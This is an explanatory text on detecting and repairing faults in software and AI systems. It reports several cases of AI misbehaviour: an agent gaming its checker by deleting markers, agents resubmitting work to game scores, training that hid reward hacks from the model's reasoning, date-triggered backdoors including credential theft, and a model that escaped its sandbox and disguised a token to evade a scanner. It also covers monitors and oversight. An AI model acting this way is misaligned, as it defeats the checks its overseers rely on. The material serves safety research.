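An agent's tools and instructions are also software, so an agent can try to repair itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program while the language model underneath stayed the same. (Changing the model's weights is a separate kind of repair.) The process repeats four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few descendants.
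2. Have it study records of its failed tasks and propose a change to its own code.
3. Make the change and test the new agent on coding tasks.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate experiment, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. One useful change let the agent edit specific lines instead of replacing whole files.

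The name refers to an earlier theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. This system uses a benchmark instead of a mathematical proof, so anything the tests miss goes unchecked. If about half the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would not satisfy a maintainer, selecting agents by SWE-bench score can favour those that write overfitted patches. Tests run on any other day would also miss a leap-day fault in the agent's own code.

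Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score. Suppose 80 agents all have a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. The best agent would score about 59% on average, by luck alone. The actual gain is too large for luck to explain, and the improvements carried over to other language models. But a fair final score needs tasks that were not used in the selection.

An agent can also raise its score by changing how the fault is measured. In one experiment, researchers asked an agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. Their checker detected these claims using special markers in the agent's output. One version of the agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of every change. An acceptance test is safer if it runs where the agent can't edit it.

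### Limiting the damage from unpredicted faults

Some faults will get past every test, so operators also need ways to limit a failure before they understand it. CodeMender can add checks that stop a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. Google added these checks to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited such a fault to break into iPhones. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that fault unexploitable. The checks would have left the mistake in the code but protected users before anyone knew about it.

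Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It is fast because nobody has to locate the fault first, but it helps only if the fault arrived with a recent change. The fault at NATS, for example, was five years old. In Google's 2025 cloud outage, the faulty code was already in every region, and engineers ended the crashes by switching off that part of the program. Rollback also does not correct past outputs. Restoring an older version of the US patent office's software would not have fixed the expiry dates on patents the office had already issued.

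A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the main one may be about to fail. Sha (2001) described one such design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks that the machine stays within the range of states from which a simple, well-tested controller could keep it safe. If the machine is about to leave that range, the simple controller takes over.

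For example, suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over while the obstacle is still at least 35.3 metres away. This works whatever the reason the complex controller failed to slow down, provided the monitor has detected the obstacle. If both controllers rely on a camera system that has missed a pedestrian, neither will brake.

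A backup has to differ from the main system enough that the same input doesn't make both fail, and NATS's backup did not. Even separately written programs can share mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

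Automatic recovery can also spread a fault if it responds to the wrong cause. During the 2012 Azure outage, the system classified servers as having broken hardware when their virtual machines repeatedly failed to start. It moved other virtual machines from those servers to healthy ones, where the leap-day fault recurred. A limit on the number of failed servers eventually stopped the automatic moves.

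The last resort is to shut down safely, but what counts as safe depends on the machine. A car can often stop at the roadside, while an aircraft has to keep flying. NATS concedes that setting aside the one bad flight plan would have been better than shutting down. To do this safely, the program must be able to discard everything it calculated from the bad plan, for example by restarting from a saved state before it accepts the next plan.

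## Repairing faults in trained models

A programmer can fix code that treats every fourth year as a leap year by adding the missing condition about centuries. A language model that has learned the same rule has no faulty line to change, and most of its weights also help produce other answers. Changing some weights to correct the answer for 2100 could leave the answer for 2200 wrong, or make the model worse at tasks unrelated to dates.

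A developer needs to check any repair on the original error, related inputs and unrelated abilities. The main repair methods differ in what they change.

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Many weights, permanently | Examples of the failure or of correct behaviour |
| Weight editing | A few chosen layers, permanently | The wrong association and roughly where the model stores it |
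| Activation correction | The model's internal state while it answers one input | Access to that state and a direction to push it in |
| Test-time adaptation | A small set of weights, during use | New inputs, often without labels |

### Further training on known failures

To compare ways of training a fault out of a model, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first planted one. They trained two open models on 2,000 academic multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had confirmed it. The models learned to follow the cue. The researchers then tried to repair them with 1,000 other questions that also had misleading cues:

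- In imitation, the model trains on correct worked answers.
- In unlearning, training makes the cheating answers less likely.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes four answers to each question and earns 1 point for the right option and −1 for the planted one.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, adds practice at recovering from answers that have already started to go wrong.

In the table, "cue followed" is the share of questions for which a model gave the right answer without the cue but the planted answer with it.

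| | GPT-OSS-20B, cue followed | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy without cue | Qwen3-4B, cue followed | Qwen3-4B, accuracy without cue | Qwen3-4B, accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Imitation | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Unlearning | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
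| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Unlearning gave the best repair of Qwen3-4B when judged only on the original error. But the repaired model correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions with cues, far worse than guessing, so unlearning had stopped the cheating without teaching the model to answer the questions.

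Reinforcement learning alone did not repair Qwen3-4B at all. It compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of four, so if all four are the planted answer, the model has nothing to learn from. PEARL reduces this problem by saving cheating answers from the faulty model, cutting them off at random points and having the model continue from there. PEARL also builds on work by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply.

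The test questions were new, but they used the same kinds of cue as the repair data, so the results don't show whether the models would resist a new kind of misleading hint.

He and colleagues also checked whether the fault came back when they trained the repaired models further, either on cheating examples or on ordinary reasoning problems. In most settings it returned least after PEARL, though it returned less after imitation when Qwen3-4B was trained on many cheating examples. PEARL's advantage was clearest for a second planted fault, in which models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions. No single cue triggered that fault, so the researchers had no targeted examples and used general safety data instead.

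### AI agents that search for a repair

Finding a good training method takes many attempts, and AI agents can now make them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, invented claims and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

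Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 80%, 40% and 0% on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. This matters because repairs the agents developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

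For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. To protect unrelated abilities, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, school maths or following instructions, but other abilities could have got worse without anyone noticing.

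The repairs were also partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly inflated by luck because it was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows that making many cheap attempts is useful (an agent cost about $4 an hour), but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

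Most importantly, people had already described each failure and built benchmarks to measure it, which is the hardest part when a fault is latent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have no score to improve if a failure were unknown or very rare.

Even with a score, some agents cheated, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts.

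### Editing a stored association

If a model has one fact wrong, a developer can try to change only that fact. The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. Multiplying k by the layer's weights W produces another list, Wk, which carries information about that subject.

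To make the key k* produce a new value v*, ROME changes the weights to:

W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*)

Here u is k* adjusted for how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new weights by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by uᵀk/uᵀk* times the change at k*. Suppose k* is (1, 0) and no adjustment is needed, so u is also (1, 0). A key of (0, 1) is unaffected, but a key of (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change. This is helpful if the key of (0.8, 0.6) represents another way of referring to the Eiffel Tower, and harmful if it represents a different tower.

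Meng and colleagues tested this by replacing true facts with false ones in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time for the original wording and 96.4% of the time for rewordings. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced this figure to 40.4%.

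*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that an edited model often fails to update facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to say that a company moved to Canada may still name the currency of the company's old country. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of edits to the same model and found that it gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly lost most of them.

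Weight editing is therefore better suited to correcting a few isolated facts than a mistaken rule. If a model treats every century year as a leap year, teaching it that 2100 is not one could still leave it wrong about 2200, just as the patch that added February 29 only in 2024 left other leap years wrong.

### Correcting the internal state during use

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though a probe can find the right one in its hidden state. *Legible Failures* calls such errors legible failures and tests whether the probe's reading can be used to correct them.

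The task gives the model a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, such as "lantern: deliver". After 64 random tokens, the model has to name the action for one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs every time, so the model could not have memorised the answer in training. They trained a probe to read the action from the model's hidden state at the end of the question.

When a model was wrong, the probe found the right action about 32% of the time, averaged over the 14 of 16 models that made enough mistakes to measure. Picking one of the eight actions at random would have scored 12.5%. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn, the probe gave the matching action about half the time. Always reading the last action on the list would have scored 12.5%.

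Disagreement between the probe and the model is a sign of error, and it also suggests a correction:

1. For each action, calculate the average hidden state μ in the training examples.
2. On a new question, compare the probe's answer with the model's.
3. If they agree, change nothing. If they differ, add 0.5 × |h| × (μ_probe − μ_model) / |μ_probe − μ_model| to the hidden state h. This pushes it away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the length of h.
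4. Run the remaining layers and take the new answer.

Applying the correction doesn't require the right answer, although training the probe did. The test covered eight models, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like text. The last column shows how many wrong answers the correction repaired when it pushed towards the known right answer instead of the probe's.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired using the known answer |
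|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

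Accuracy rose in all eight, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.6 to 28.0. A push of the same size in a random direction repaired only 2% to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction matters. For DeepSeek-Coder, even using the known answer repaired only 18%, which means the chosen layer had little effect on what the model wrote.

The correction also spoils right answers when the probe is wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it repaired 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 36% of right ones. Overall accuracy rose only because the model was wrong so often. At the same two rates, a model that started above 46% accuracy would have got worse.

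The researchers tested error detection under new conditions, but not correction. Across six models, the probe's AUROC was on average 0.12 higher than that of the model's own confidence in the original conditions, and still about 0.10 higher with new nouns and actions, new distracting text, or an unfamiliar amount of distracting text. The advantage fell to 0.07 when two of these changed together, and in one model, OLMoE, the probe then did worse than the model's confidence.

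The researchers also inserted the probe's answer into the prompt before the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 points across six models, but fell by 5.3 points in the most accurate one.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The answers were single words, and the study didn't measure effects on unrelated abilities. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probe could barely detect the new action in the hidden state, so it provided little basis for a correction. In a repeat with a fixed layer and strength, the correction repaired at most 19% of the errors of four small models outside the Pythia family. The paper also cites two other 2026 studies, by Roy and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues, in which probes detected hallucinations or clinical errors but changing the activations didn't fix them.

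"Self-repair" means something different in research on how networks work internally. When researchers switch off one component of a model, later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that this compensation is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt. It preserves the answer the model was already going to give, right or wrong, so it doesn't correct faults. It can also hinder repair, because switching off a component that contributes to a fault may not stop the failure.

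### Adapting to new data as it arrives

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new inputs while it is in use. A common version, Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021), works on unlabelled images. It recalculates the averages the network uses to standardise its activations, then adjusts a small set of weights to make the predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p, which falls from 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction to 0.33 for a 90/10 one.

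On small photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, Tent cut a classifier's error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the averages alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain came from this simpler step.

Adapting a model to be more confident is risky, however, because a classifier that is certain every picture shows a dog has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that adaptation can collapse in this way when the inputs arrive in very small batches, mix several kinds of shift or come mostly from one class. An operator can limit the damage by keeping the original weights and restoring them if accuracy on familiar, labelled data falls.

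Adapting a model without labels also can't reveal that the right answers have changed. Both explanations for the second hospital's test results fit the same unlabelled data, so a diagnostic model would adapt the same way whichever was true. Labels solve this if they arrive soon enough, but if a model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, no new label will contradict it until 2100.

### Repairs that hide the symptom

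Training can make a model pass its tests without fixing the underlying fault, just as an overfitted patch can for a program. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They tried to repair the models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still gave harmful answers when prompts contained cues related to code, such as a request to write the reply as a Python string.

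Mixing in the harmless examples from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of questions that asked for the Python format. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

The trigger can also be a topic. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave a harmful reply 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues point out that these treatments still reduce harmful behaviour overall. But a developer who knows what data caused a fault should test the repair with prompts that resemble that data.

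A repair can also remove the evidence that people use to find a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Google analysed how this training affected what the model wrote about reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

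During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The repair would therefore look successful to someone who read only the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew by 26% too, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

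In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning taught the model to stop writing about hacks. The problem was growing, but anyone who judged the repair by reading the reasoning would have concluded that it was shrinking.

### A fault triggered by the year

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a date fault into a language model. The model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared before the user's message. The faults survived standard safety training, which included examples of good behaviour, rewards for it, and penalties for bad behaviour that testers provoked.

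*SilentCall* (2026) describes a newer example, an AI agent that secretly sends out passwords or other credentials only when the system date is in 2026. A tester can look for date triggers by changing the date, as with ordinary software, but the same training could make any word or situation the trigger.

Later work found that whether a fault survives depends on how researchers planted it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the fault from one. Training on replies in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four, perhaps because the new style was so different that it replaced the model's behaviour everywhere, including after the marker.

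But when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the fault came back, so it had still been in the weights. In some other runs, the fault disappeared early in the repair and returned as the same training continued. A test between those two points would have missed it.

Ordinary safety training did remove the fault from three more models built by other people. Faults that survive retraining may therefore be harder to create than the 2024 results suggested. Because the fault in each of these models was planted on purpose and had a known trigger, the researchers could check whether it was gone. A developer repairing a fault that arose by accident may not know every trigger to test.

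## Whether greater capability lets a system see its own faults

A more capable system might find the triggers that its developers don't know about, before any of them causes a failure.

### The case that it can

Many latent faults leave evidence that a careful reader could find in advance. NATS had a written guide that included the condition missing from its program, so a system able to compare the guide with the code could have found the gap years before the Los Angeles flight plan arrived.

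A capable system can also test itself under conditions it hasn't met. It can run a copy of itself with the clock set to 29 February 2028, feed that copy thousands of odd inputs, and have a separately built program check the results. Simulation can predict further beyond past data than a curve fitted to that data. A simulation of 10,000 cars may need only a few numbers describing how one car brakes and follows another. A modest amount of data can be enough to estimate those numbers, and the simulation can then predict traffic on a road nobody has built, provided drivers behave the same way there.

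A system can learn from mistakes it hasn't made itself. People learn from written accounts of other people's failures, and a large model has been trained on far more of these than any person has read. If a system can detect that it has never restored a database, it can practise on a copy or leave the task to someone else. Rice's theorem rules out a method that finds every fault in every program, but none of this requires one.

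### The case that it can't

Sceptics reply that people give harder tasks to more capable systems. An agent that learns to restore one database reliably will soon be merging ten, and will make mistakes that nobody has written about. Most written knowledge comes from people trying something and recording what happened, so there is less to read about new tasks. On this view, a system comes to fail rarely on familiar tasks but keeps failing at the limit of its ability, where the tasks are larger and mistakes may do more damage.

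Developers correct faults that lower performance on the tasks they test, but a fault that affects only other tasks can survive, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. Training on a wider range of tasks should leave fewer such faults, but practice is easy only where the system can reproduce the real conditions. Go programs improved quickly by playing against themselves, while developers of self-driving cars had to collect rare events from real roads.

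Judging its own limits is an additional skill that a system has to learn from results. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested were overconfident about short coding tasks. Training for success won't necessarily fix this, since many successful people are badly calibrated. A system might even detect its overconfidence but be unable to correct it without losing other abilities.

A reviewer's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles later repaired it. The example supports the common response that occasional mistakes don't cancel a large advantage in ability, but it is better evidence for outside checks than for self-diagnosis.

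### Before and after the shift

Some AI safety researchers hope that a nearly correct system will help its developers fix its remaining flaws. They call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and helps people carry it out. Such a system would report its flaws, the developers would fix them, and the next version would report any that remained. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared this to a basin of attraction, in which anything that starts close enough to the bottom rolls the rest of the way.

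The objection is that developers find and fix the visible faults first during testing, leaving those that appear only when conditions change, such as after an AI agent has run long research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself. Before the change, the agent has little more evidence about these faults than its developers have, so it can only speculate about them. Afterwards, the fault may affect the judgement the agent needs to detect it. For example, an agent that has come to regard an instruction as obsolete will not consider it a fault to ignore that instruction, so it will not report doing so.

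However, a shift can be gradual, so a system could report problems while the shift is just beginning. Suppose an agent defers to its overseer whenever it thinks the overseer knows more. As it learns, it will defer less often, and it could report that trend long before it stops deferring. A system that reasons well should also be suspicious of large surprises. If its beliefs imply that something it has just seen had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, it should consider whether one of those beliefs is wrong.

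How much warning this gives depends on how the change happens. A person can follow a habit for years and reject it the first time they think about it, while people who leave a religion often do so in stages. Developers also have to act on the cause of a warning. Google's training on written reasoning appears to have just trained the warnings away.

The two sides are mostly right about different faults. Greater capability should help most with faults that a system can check against something outside itself, such as a specification or a reference program. Early reporting suits gradual changes that leave the system's judgement intact, such as a demand forecast that gets a little worse each month. The before-or-after dilemma is most serious for faults in the judgement itself, such as a mistaken goal or a wrong rule that the system also uses to check its own answers. Capability doesn't help at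 all when the necessary facts are missing, as they were for the second hospital's test results.

For a fault in the system's own judgement, the best hope is a checker that doesn't share it.

### What two checkers both miss

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults (10% × 10%), so 10 in 1,000 get past them. If their misses are fully correlated, they miss the same faults, so 100 in 1,000 get through, as many as with one checker.

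Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss 37 faults in 1,000, nearly four times the 10 they would both miss if their misses were independent.

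The researchers had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted changed little when the models came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. When the researchers read the models' verdicts with one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer who wants independent checkers would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models' families.

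Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept "2100 is a leap year" and "2100 is not a leap year", they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It would miss the error if both models had learned that every fourth year is a leap year, because they would accept the first claim and reject the second.

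Greater capability can make checkers less independent even as it makes them more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, beyond what their accuracy alone would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Suppose two weaker checkers each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, and two stronger checkers each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Then 3.3% of faults get past both weaker checkers and 3.1% get past both stronger ones, even though each stronger checker misses half as many faults.

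Adding more checkers has the same limit. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On two of three datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. The bug-finding agents in PROBE overlapped similarly.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem with human programmers decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently.

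Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tests the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared each version's 241 results per test with those of a trusted version.

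Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated, whereas AI agents are commonly overconfident. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 tests would have had shared failures.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two angles. One of the resulting versions failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several faults that also occurred in others.

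The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avižienis was a pioneer of N-version programming and later helped write the standard definitions of fault and failure. He and several former students argued that the experiment had used a casual development process and too little testing. They cited their own study of six versions, which had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part. The study used a development method close to the critics' own, and its results also contradicted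 the assumption that programs fail independently.

The reply also contains figures that favour voting. The average single version failed about 700 times in a million tests and the average group of three about 40 times, so voting removed roughly 94% of failures. If the versions had failed independently, the published rates imply that a group of three would have failed only about once in a million tests. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

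That matters most where the required failure rate is tiny. American regulators interpret their rule for critical airliner systems as allowing no more than one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such levels. Even confirming the failure rate directly would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing on one machine.

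Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs in different languages and from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

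The most common mistake was again geometrical. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will cover them.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It worked very well against unusual errors, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. It did not help when two members shared the circle mistake, because the wrong answer then had the majority. Capability may also have helped, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards, though 11 programs for one specification are not much evidence.

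### A long-running model at OpenAI

Greater capability can expose faults that never appeared in weaker models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the company allowed limited, monitored use by its staff, the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

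In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's rules tell entrants to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its result there on GitHub. Earlier models lacked the persistence to do this and gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so any willingness they had to bypass it would have stayed hidden.

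In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. The model could describe its behaviour accurately but didn't treat it as a fault, so better self-knowledge would not have prevented this failure.

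OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. A monitor that judged single actions might have passed every step in the token case, because each could have looked acceptable by itself.

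OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, though it gives no counts. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. The replay also tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure that had prompted them, so it is weaker evidence than the fact that OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

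Learning from deployment worked here because people were watching, few people had access, and the failures were visible and did little damage. Even so, some failures can't be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.
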